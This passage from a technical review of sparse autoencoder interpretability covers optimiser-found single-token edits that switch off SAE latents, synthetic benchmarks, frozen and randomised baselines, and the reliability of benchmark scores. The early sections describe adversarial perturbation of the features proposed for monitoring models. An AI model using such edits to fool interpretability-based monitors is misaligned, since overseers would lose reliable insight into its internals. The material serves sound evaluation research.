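The ratio ignores how strongly a latent fires, so losing a barely active latent counts as much as losing the strongest one. It also counts a switch between two near-duplicate latents as a full change. Some studies, such as *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared latents by the number active in at least one of the texts. In the example, the Jaccard index is 10/70, or 0.14, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

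An altered text can move away from the original's latents in any direction, or towards the latents of an unrelated text. The aim can be to shift the whole set or to switch one latent on or off. In each case, an optimiser looks for one replaced or appended token that has the desired effect. (One experiment allowed three appended tokens.)

### How far the whole set moves

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B with a TopK SAE at layer 20 and Gemma-2-9B with a JumpReLU SAE at layer 30. Both SAEs have about 131,000 latents. The revised version also covers a narrower SAE for Gemma-2-9B and two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The texts were news headlines (AG News), film-review sentences (SST-2), harmful requests (AdvBench) and generated sentences about art and science. Each text was followed by the prompt "The previous sentence is about", which leads the model to summarize the text.

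Changing one token typically reduced the overlap with the original to between 20% and 30%. Optimising towards an unrelated text could nearly double the overlap with it. The table gives the average percentage overlap at several depths, from the first version's experiments with appended tokens on the art and science sentences. The two middle columns come from the experiment that allowed three tokens, and the last from one that allowed a single token.

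| Model and layer | With an unrelated text, before | With an unrelated text, after | With the original, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 10 | 41.7 | 57.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 32.4 | 56.5 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 21.4 | 51.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 10 | 47.2 | 64.8 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 36.1 | 57.9 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 30 | 30.1 | 50.8 | 14.5 |
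| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 15.7 | 39.1 | 6.3 |

Unrelated texts already share many latents, probably in part because they all end with the same prompt. More than half of the 57% overlap with an unrelated text existed before the change, so the change had a smaller effect than that figure suggests.

In deeper layers, the altered text kept fewer of its original active latents, and its latents also matched those of the unrelated text less closely. Li and colleagues suggest that deeper layers represent meaning in a more abstract and distributed way, which makes a set of latents easier to disrupt but harder to reproduce. They attribute the trend to the language models rather than to the SAEs.

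Part of the disruption carries over from one SAE to another. Sentences with a token chosen to disturb the latents of Llama-3-8B lost about 89% of their overlap with the originals in that model and about 45% in Gemma-2-9B. An out-of-place token may therefore change the active latents considerably even in an SAE it wasn't chosen to disturb.

### Switching single latents

In their tests on single latents, Li and colleagues mostly chose those that were most or least active on their texts. The optimiser could switch more than 60% of the selected latents, and about 90% when the aim was to turn them off. It consistently failed to turn on the latents with the lowest activations, probably because many of these never fire.

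They also tried latents with clear, consistent labels on Neuronpedia, using sentences that activated them most strongly. One of these latents fires on verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell", and another on "was", "has" and "is". Replacing one token switched each of them off. In the first case, the replaced token came before "hurled", which stayed in the sentence, so the latent must depend on context as well as on the verb, and a label that only lists verbs leaves this out. But these two latents are examples where the replacement worked, so they don't show how often replacing one token switches off a well-labeled latent.

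### When one token changes the meaning

The use of edit distance rests on an assumption about meaning:

L₁ × edit distance ≤ distance in meaning ≤ L₂ × edit distance

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants that hold for all pairs of texts. The upper bound is supposed to ensure that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly. But if there is a largest possible distance in meaning, setting L₂ to that distance satisfies the bound for every pair, because two different texts are always at least one edit apart. The bound is useful only if L₂ is small, and the word "not" is a counterexample to that. "The treatment is safe" and "The treatment is not safe" are one edit apart and contradict each other.

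The lower bound fails too, because an exact paraphrase can change many words without changing the meaning at all. In a set of 11,457 sentences with ChatGPT paraphrases, *Sentence Smith* (2025) found an average Jaccard index of only 0.40 between the words of the two versions. This failure matters less for the experiments, which use target texts on clearly different subjects.

An SAE that represents negation well should respond to "not". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) selects latents by how much more active they are in negative sentences than in positive ones. If adding "not" activates such a latent, the SAE has detected a real change of meaning, yet the test would count this as instability. An optimiser that maximises the change in the latents may also favour tokens that change the meaning a lot.

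Negation can't easily explain the loss of 30 latents out of 40. Both sentences about the treatment are in English and concern its safety, so most latents for their content should stay on. In every row of the table, the altered text shared fewer latents with its original than two unrelated texts shared on average. If the token had only given the sentence a new subject, the overlap should have been closer to that average. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the optimiser selects for low overlap while the figure for unrelated texts is an average. The altered texts may be unusual in a way that also switches off latents common to most ordinary sentences.

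Li and colleagues address the objection more directly by checking what remains in the model's own activations. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to detect one concept: whether a request is harmful, a headline is about business, a review is positive, or a sentence concerns art or the humanities. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then ran it on 600 altered texts and measured how much its miss rate rose, in percentage points.

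| Model | Harmful request | Business news | Positive review | Art or humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The largest rise corresponds to 27 more misses in 600 texts. The review probe is the most relevant to negation, since a "not" in the right place would turn a positive review into a negative one. Its small rise in misses suggests that few of the changes reversed a review's sentiment, provided the probe handles negation properly, which some classifiers don't.

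The other probes are less informative about meaning, because a headline can change from reporting a profit to reporting a loss and still be about business. As a second check, Li and colleagues compared summaries that the model wrote of the original and altered texts. The inserted tokens rarely appeared in the summaries, but in one published example, the summary of an altered sentence about a memorial statue was about mathematics. So the objection holds for some altered texts, but the broad concept usually remained in the activations.

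This doesn't establish that the SAE is more fragile than the model's activations. The optimiser targeted the latents and affected the probe only as a side effect, so an optimiser aimed at the probe might have made it fail as well. The comparison is also between one probe and a whole set of latents. A fairer test would train a classifier on the latents and check whether it still detects the concept after the change, which it might well do. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) found that sparse codes for images changed under distortions that left the object recognisable, but that a classifier trained on the codes could be robust to those distortions if it had many labelled examples.

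### Worst-case and typical instability

The optimiser's results show the most damaging change it can find, but not how often an ordinary change of wording does similar damage. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a sentence of 20 tokens has about 5 million possible single-token replacements. If one in a million of these switches a latent off, there are about five for an optimiser to find, but a random replacement would almost never have that effect.

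To estimate typical instability, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of a text, each with one token replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original's active latents was 66% to 73%, depending on the model and SAE. At that rate, about 28 of 40 active latents would remain, compared with 8 to 12 in the worst case. Some of this loss is legitimate, because a latent for a particular word should switch off when the word is gone, and synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

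Synonym replacement did not turn any of the individually selected latents on or off. The result is uninformative about turning latents on, since the optimiser couldn't do that either. It is encouraging that none turned off, because the selected latents were the most active ones. The latents that drop out under ordinary rewording must mostly be weaker, which fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that latents near the TopK cut-off are the easiest to lose.

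*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many latents that the noun had activated. A red car is still a car, so if the active latents were a list of properties, adding "red" should only make the list longer. The same study found that natural texts with overlapping sets of active latents tend to be related in meaning. Overlap can therefore help to find similar texts, even though the active latents aren't a reliable list of what a text contains.

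### Discarding or qualifying labels

Li and colleagues suggest using their optimiser to filter out unreliable interpretations, but as a pass-or-fail test it would discard too much. If the optimiser can turn off about 90% of the selected latents, the remaining 10% or so may include latents that are almost always active, which are very stable but carry little information about any particular text.

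It is better to start with ordinary rewordings than with changes found by an optimiser, and to record how often each candidate latent stays on. Suppose an analyst writes 50 rewordings of texts about dissent, and people who haven't seen the activations confirm that the meaning is the same. A "dissent" latent that stays on in 48 of them can keep its label for ordinary text. If it stays on in only 20, the analyst should discard the label or narrow it to the wordings that activate the latent. A latent that passes this test but fails against the optimiser is still useful for finding examples of the concept, but not for ruling the concept out.

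The analyst also needs edits that change the meaning, because a latent that is always active would pass any test of stability. A latent for praise should activate on "good" but not on "not good". *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* compares the overlap in active latents between a sentence and its paraphrase with the overlap between sentences that differ in meaning. It also compares Serbian sentences in Cyrillic and Latin script, which changes nearly every character but not the language or content.

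### Whether denoising improves robustness

Nobody appears to have shown that a denoising step improves results on this test. Li and colleagues warn in the abstract of the published version that SAE representations might be unsuitable for monitoring models "without further denoising or postprocessing", but they leave developing such methods to future work. SDCV, which denoises concept vectors, only amplifies latents that are already active, so it would not change the overlap ratio if k covers all active latents.

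Training methods come closer to a solution. The repair by Huang and colleagues made rare latents more stable under paraphrase in GPT-2 Small, but not in Gemma-2-9B. After the repair, 54% of texts still had a very narrow gap at the cut-off, so an optimiser might still find many latents that are easy to displace. They also tried contrastive alignment, which trains the SAE to give paraphrases similar activations. This lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.585 to 0.505. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) hides some tokens during training, but it targets feature absorption and performance on unfamiliar data, which are different problems.

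Anyone who tests a denoised SAE this way should rerun the optimiser on the new SAE. Changes the optimiser found for one model lost about half their effect on another, so reusing old altered texts could make the new SAE look more robust than it is.

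## Checking whether the scores can tell signal from noise

If a denoised SAE scores higher than the original, its latents may be cleaner, or something else may have raised the score. Comparing the latents with the language model's true features would show which, but nobody has a list of those features. Researchers instead train SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose, or they damage part of an SAE or of the language model and check whether the scores fall.

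### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Each feature had a random direction, and the features activated independently, with an average of 20 active at once. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its decoder directions. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the features could be found in this data, and the other designs failed because of how they train.

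In a second version, the most common features were active in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

These percentages count rare and common features equally. With the frequencies in this test, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of this activity with few correct latents. The TopK SAE may have missed very little of a typical activation, but an analyst looking for a rare concept would probably not find it.

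The test's recovery rates may also understate how well these designs work on a real model, unless the model has far more features than the SAE has latents. The test has 32 features per dimension, to match the 32 latents per dimension in many SAEs for language models, but at the same ratio, random directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. In the test's 100 dimensions, a feature typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour. With 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, which is the same ratio, that cosine is about 0.09.

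### Features that depend on one another

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test in which features depend on one another, as "poodle" depends on "dog". It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, and two children of the same parent can't fire together. To add further correlations, the generator draws correlated random numbers from a bell curve, one per feature, and switches on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold set by how often that feature should fire.

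The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. One score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs latents with true features one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm, and averages the pairs' cosines rather than their correlations. An F1 score measures how well each latent's firing matches that of its closest feature.

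Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 of any SAE design, at about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained on the activations averaged 0.974. The probes had an advantage because they learned from the correct answers for each feature. With a higher L0, latents missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms, so changing L0 didn't bring F1 close to perfect.

Reconstruction quality did not predict these scores well. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which makes features overlap more, these SAEs explained more variance but their MCC and F1 fell. Stronger correlations between features also raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as expected from feature hedging.

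Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on this benchmark and got a different ranking. They averaged the highest cosine similarity between true and learned features, without pairing the features one-to-one. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.644 and Matryoshka scored 0.309, the lowest of the four designs. With 100 active latents, TopK scored 0.825 and Matryoshka 0.375. The two groups trained and scored their SAEs differently, so the results don't show which design is better. Success on known features depends on more than the design, so anyone who relies on such a test should run it with the training settings they plan to use.

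Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that features are directions. Their data can support only the claim about SAEs. SAEs fail even when every feature is a direction, but a real model might also have features that aren't directions, which would be a second source of failure.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three frozen baselines on real activations. In the Frozen Decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values while the encoder learns. In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each decoder direction can move up to about 37 degrees from its starting value (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

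The four scores include explained variance, the labelling score and single-latent probing. The labelling score measures how well a language model can use a latent's label to predict where the latent fires. Single-latent probing picks the latent whose average activation differs most between two classes of text, and measures how accurately a classifier can separate the classes using only that latent.

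The fourth, RAVEL, tests editing. To change the country the model associates with Paris, the test replaces some latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones. After a perfect edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French. The RAVEL score averages success at changing the intended attribute ("cause") and at preserving the others ("isolation").

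The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Labelling | Single-latent probing | RAVEL editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | plotted only | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

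No single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on all four scores. According to the abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but those results come from two different baselines. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 for probing but did much worse at editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 for editing but did worse at probing.

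Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions of the Frozen Decoder in the table to follow the variation in real activations, so it is also not entirely random. Drawing them evenly from all possible directions instead lowered explained variance from 0.570 to 0.430.

The paper makes 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen one, across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, with three seeds each. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for single-latent probing and 20 for editing. The paper says roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons were not significant, but 19 of 60 is closer to a third. With only three seeds, a non-significant result is also weak evidence that the two SAEs perform equally. For the probing scores of 0.721 and 0.692, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.08, so the trained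 SAE could still have a sizeable advantage.

The editing scores should be compared with 0.5, the average score of an edit that changes nothing. Such an edit has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, provided the model answered correctly to begin with. The Frozen Decoder's 0.554 is barely above that average. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and its frozen versions scored 0.491 to 0.509. The trained and frozen SAEs did match there, but perhaps only because none of them could edit the model well.

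Chance accuracy in single-latent probing is 0.5 when two classes are equally common, but random directions can beat it. Suppose the class means lie six standard deviations apart along the ideal direction, with equal noise in every direction. A classifier using the ideal direction would be 99.9% accurate. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with the ideal one, so the means would be 0.54 standard deviations apart along it, giving an accuracy of 61%. The Frozen Encoder's score of 0.638 is therefore not surprising. With the best five latents instead of one, the trained SAE scored 0.849 and the Frozen Encoder 0.731, increasing the trained SAE's lead from 0.083 to 0.118.

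### Scores that ignore the decoder

Two of the four scores don't depend on the decoder directions. Chanin (2026) showed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but contributed another latent's direction. He also tested an SAE with random weights and the same L0. The probing scores here use five latents.

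| SAE | Probing | Labelling | RAVEL editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling did not change the probing and labelling scores, but it ruined editing. (Scores below 0.5 suggest that the interventions also damaged answers that should have stayed the same.) High probing and labelling scores are therefore no evidence that a latent's decoder direction is right, which matters because steering and denoised concept vectors depend on that direction.

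Labelling and probing scores measure only the encoder, which is trained in both the Frozen Decoder and Soft-Frozen Decoder baselines. If either baseline scores well, its encoder may have learned something meaningful despite the random decoder. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter control for these two scores, and it did much worse on labelling. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

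### How far 37 degrees can take a latent

The Soft-Frozen Decoder came closest to the trained SAE in explained variance and editing, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that it could not have learned meaningful directions. They calculate a probability of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ that an arbitrary target direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions. The baseline therefore has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly.

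But a latent doesn't need to match a feature exactly to carry much of it. If a direction starts with cosine c to a target and moves straight towards it as far as the limit allows, it ends with

final cosine = 0.8c + 0.6√(1 − c²)

A direction that starts at right angles to the target can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given target typically starts at a cosine of about 0.09 and can reach 0.67. The cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.67 is more than 30 standard deviations above chance. It is also just below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required to call two latents shared.

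The Soft-Frozen Decoder is therefore not simply a random dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues also tested stricter limits. The table adds the highest cosine a direction could reach from a starting cosine of 0.09. It also includes a fully frozen decoder whose directions were drawn uniformly, as in the soft-frozen versions.

| Lowest cosine allowed | Highest reachable cosine with the target | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | RAVEL editing |
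|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0.09 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Letting the decoder directions move by up to 18 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95) raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691 and the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681, so even small movements affect these scores. The single-latent probing score didn't improve, which makes sense because it doesn't use the decoder.

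The formula shows what the limit allows, but not where training moved the directions. Comparing latents with the same index in the trained SAE and the Soft-Frozen Decoder would help show this, because both started from the same weights. If both versions of a latent moved the same way, the soft-frozen one probably learned an incomplete version of the same direction. If they moved in unrelated ways, Korznikov and colleagues' explanation that the SAE combines nearly random directions efficiently would be more convincing.

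Their own observations of ordinary training fit the first possibility at least as well. After 10% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end, and its decoder directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting values. The Soft-Frozen Decoder may therefore resemble an SAE whose training was stopped early. Its scores are a useful warning that reconstruction and editing scores can be high before the directions have settled, but a fully trained SAE that only matches them may still have learned something.

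### Autoencoders for randomised language models

The frozen baselines combine a trained language model with a partly random SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything else, and in a third, they used the model as it was before training.

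A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and the labels were then scored. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for randomised models were similar to those for trained ones. A control in which every occurrence of a token received a fresh random embedding scored near chance.

The control suggests why the other versions did well. A random network still gives each token a consistent starting vector. If an activation is x = Dz, where D is a matrix of directions and z is a sparse list of strengths, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse list. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word "cat" in a random network, and the label "the word cat" will predict the latent's activity very well. Real transformers also have non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that a random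 two-layer network can preserve or increase this sparse structure.

To measure how many different tokens activate a latent, they computed the entropy of its activation over tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers contain more abstract latents. In randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. The labelling score didn't reflect this difference because it measures how predictable a latent is, and a latent that fires on a single word is easy to predict.

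A high average labelling score is therefore not evidence of learned concepts. SAEs may still find more in a trained model than in a random one, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim otherwise. Entropy isn't a measure of meaning either, because the control with fresh random embeddings had high entropy throughout but the least interpretable latents.

### Repeating the benchmark

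Even a score that measures the right thing is of little use if it varies too much from run to run. Chanin, who is also one of the developers of SAEBench, checked six of its tests in three ways. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, then for two SAEs tested once each,

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.9s

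The √2 accounts for the variation in both scores, and 2.78 is the 95% cut-off when s is estimated from five runs. For single-latent probing, s was 0.009 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.035. The trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder differed by 0.029, which would be too small to trust if each had been tested once.

His second check used 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. He built synthetic versions of three of the tests and measured how well each one ranked the SAEs by MCC. He couldn't do this for labelling or RAVEL, because artificial features have no descriptions in words and there is no language model to edit.

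For the third check, he trained four clearly different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and tested them throughout training. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table is the spread in scores between these SAEs divided by the fluctuation between checkpoints of the same SAE. At a ratio of 1, choosing the better of two SAEs from a single checkpoint of each is close to guessing.

| Test | Score on one SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with MCC | Signal-to-noise ratio |
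|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | not tested separately | 5.4–6.6 |
| Standard probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 | 4.2 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | not testable | 2.6 |
| Labelling | 0.839 | 0.016 | not testable | 1.8 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 | 3.5–3.9 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | 1.5 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | 1.1–1.6 |
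| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 | 1.1–1.6 |

Chanin recommends against the two tests in the lower half. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two attributes. For example, if all the professors in its training texts are men and all the nurses are women, it can use gender to predict the profession. SCR switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much this improves the classifier on balanced texts. With 500 latents switched off, SAEs that had recovered the true features better tended to score worse. This is probably because a good SAE needs only a few latents for gender, so most of the 500 have little to do with gender, and switching them off damages information about the profession. Even with only 10 latents switched off, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

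Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several professions. It switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier, then measures how much more this damages that classifier than the others on average. With 10 latents switched off, the score is close to zero and smaller than the smallest reliable difference, possibly because the latents are redundant. With 50 or more, TPP fell during training for all four SAEs. With 500, it correlated with MCC on the synthetic data, but the correlation was stronger (0.71) when the test used features that the SAEs were too narrow to represent, so TPP may be measuring how features mix.

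The best test was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. It was less noisy than the standard version, probably largely because the standard version uses only five datasets, though sae-probes also tunes its classifiers more carefully. The synthetic check supports sparse probing in general but can't show that sae-probes is more valid than the standard version. In that check, nearly every SAE could detect single features with over 99% accuracy using 16 latents, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so accuracy at that setting barely separates better SAEs from worse ones. Because probing ignores the decoder, sae-probes also doesn't measure how useful an SAE is for steering.

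RAVEL's average score was stable because its two components, cause and isolation, varied in opposite directions from run to run. Each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average had one of only 0.001. If the two had varied independently, the average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.013. Someone who compared SAEs by cause score alone could easily pick the wrong one.

Small improvements were the hardest to detect. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the four versions reliably: the four reconstruction measures, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL. For several other scores, including standard probing with one latent, a different version scored best with each seed. A developer who trains one SAE with a denoising method and one without could easily mistake this variation between seeds for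 an improvement. Reconstruction error separated SAEs better than any other score, but the experiments with known features show that an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong latents.

### Controls for a denoising claim

Anyone who claims that a denoising step makes latents or concept vectors cleaner has to rule out several other explanations for a better score. The table lists a minimum set of controls.

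| Control | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Apply the same step to a Frozen Encoder and a Frozen Decoder SAE | The score improves about as much |
| Shuffle the decoder directions among the latents | Steering or editing works about as well |
| Use synthetic data with a known concept and a known confound | The result is no closer to the concept |
| Train an SAE on a randomised language model | Its latents separate the contrast set equally well |
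| Repeat training and testing with several seeds | The improvement is within the usual variation |

The frozen SAEs also need to go through the denoising step, because their scores without it show only where they started. If denoising raises steering success from 50% to 60% with a trained SAE and from 50% to 58% with a Frozen Encoder, only 2 of the 10 points depend on what the encoder learned. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is a useful third baseline, but scoring below it counts more against the trained SAE than matching it does. Korznikov and colleagues advise comparing the baselines separately on each score, which avoids reducing the result to a single pass or fail.

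Shuffling is the control that takes the least compute, because it requires no training. For a vector like SDCV's, the analyst pairs each selected latent's mean difference with another latent's direction, then rescales the vector to its original length. If the shuffled vector steers equally well, the improvement didn't come from the directions of the selected latents.

Synthetic data can show whether a method removes confounds or amplifies them. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in every positive text and is absent from the negative ones. An orthogonal confound, also of strength 1, occurs in 60% of positive texts and 30% of negative ones. The difference in means then contains 1 unit of the concept and 0.3 of the confound, and its cosine with the concept is 0.96. If the confound occurs in 90% of positive texts and 10% of negative ones, the cosine falls to 0.78. Both cases are worth testing because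 SDCV amplifies strong confounds. Training an SAE on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, while Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on the older A100 for each SAE on a real model.

The randomised language model tests the contrast set. If latents from the randomised model separate reasoning texts from other texts as well as the selected latents do, the selected latents may be responding only to lexical cues. This control works for detection but not for steering, because a randomised model produces meaningless text with or without steering.

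For the last control, three runs per method are a practical minimum. Chanin's formula for averages of three runs gives a smallest reliable difference of about 2.3s, where s is the standard deviation across runs, although he states it as 1.6s. In single-latent probing, s is 0.009, so an improvement would have to exceed about 0.02. That s includes only the variation from repeatedly testing one SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAE with three seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.026 on the same kind of test, which raises the threshold to about 0.06.
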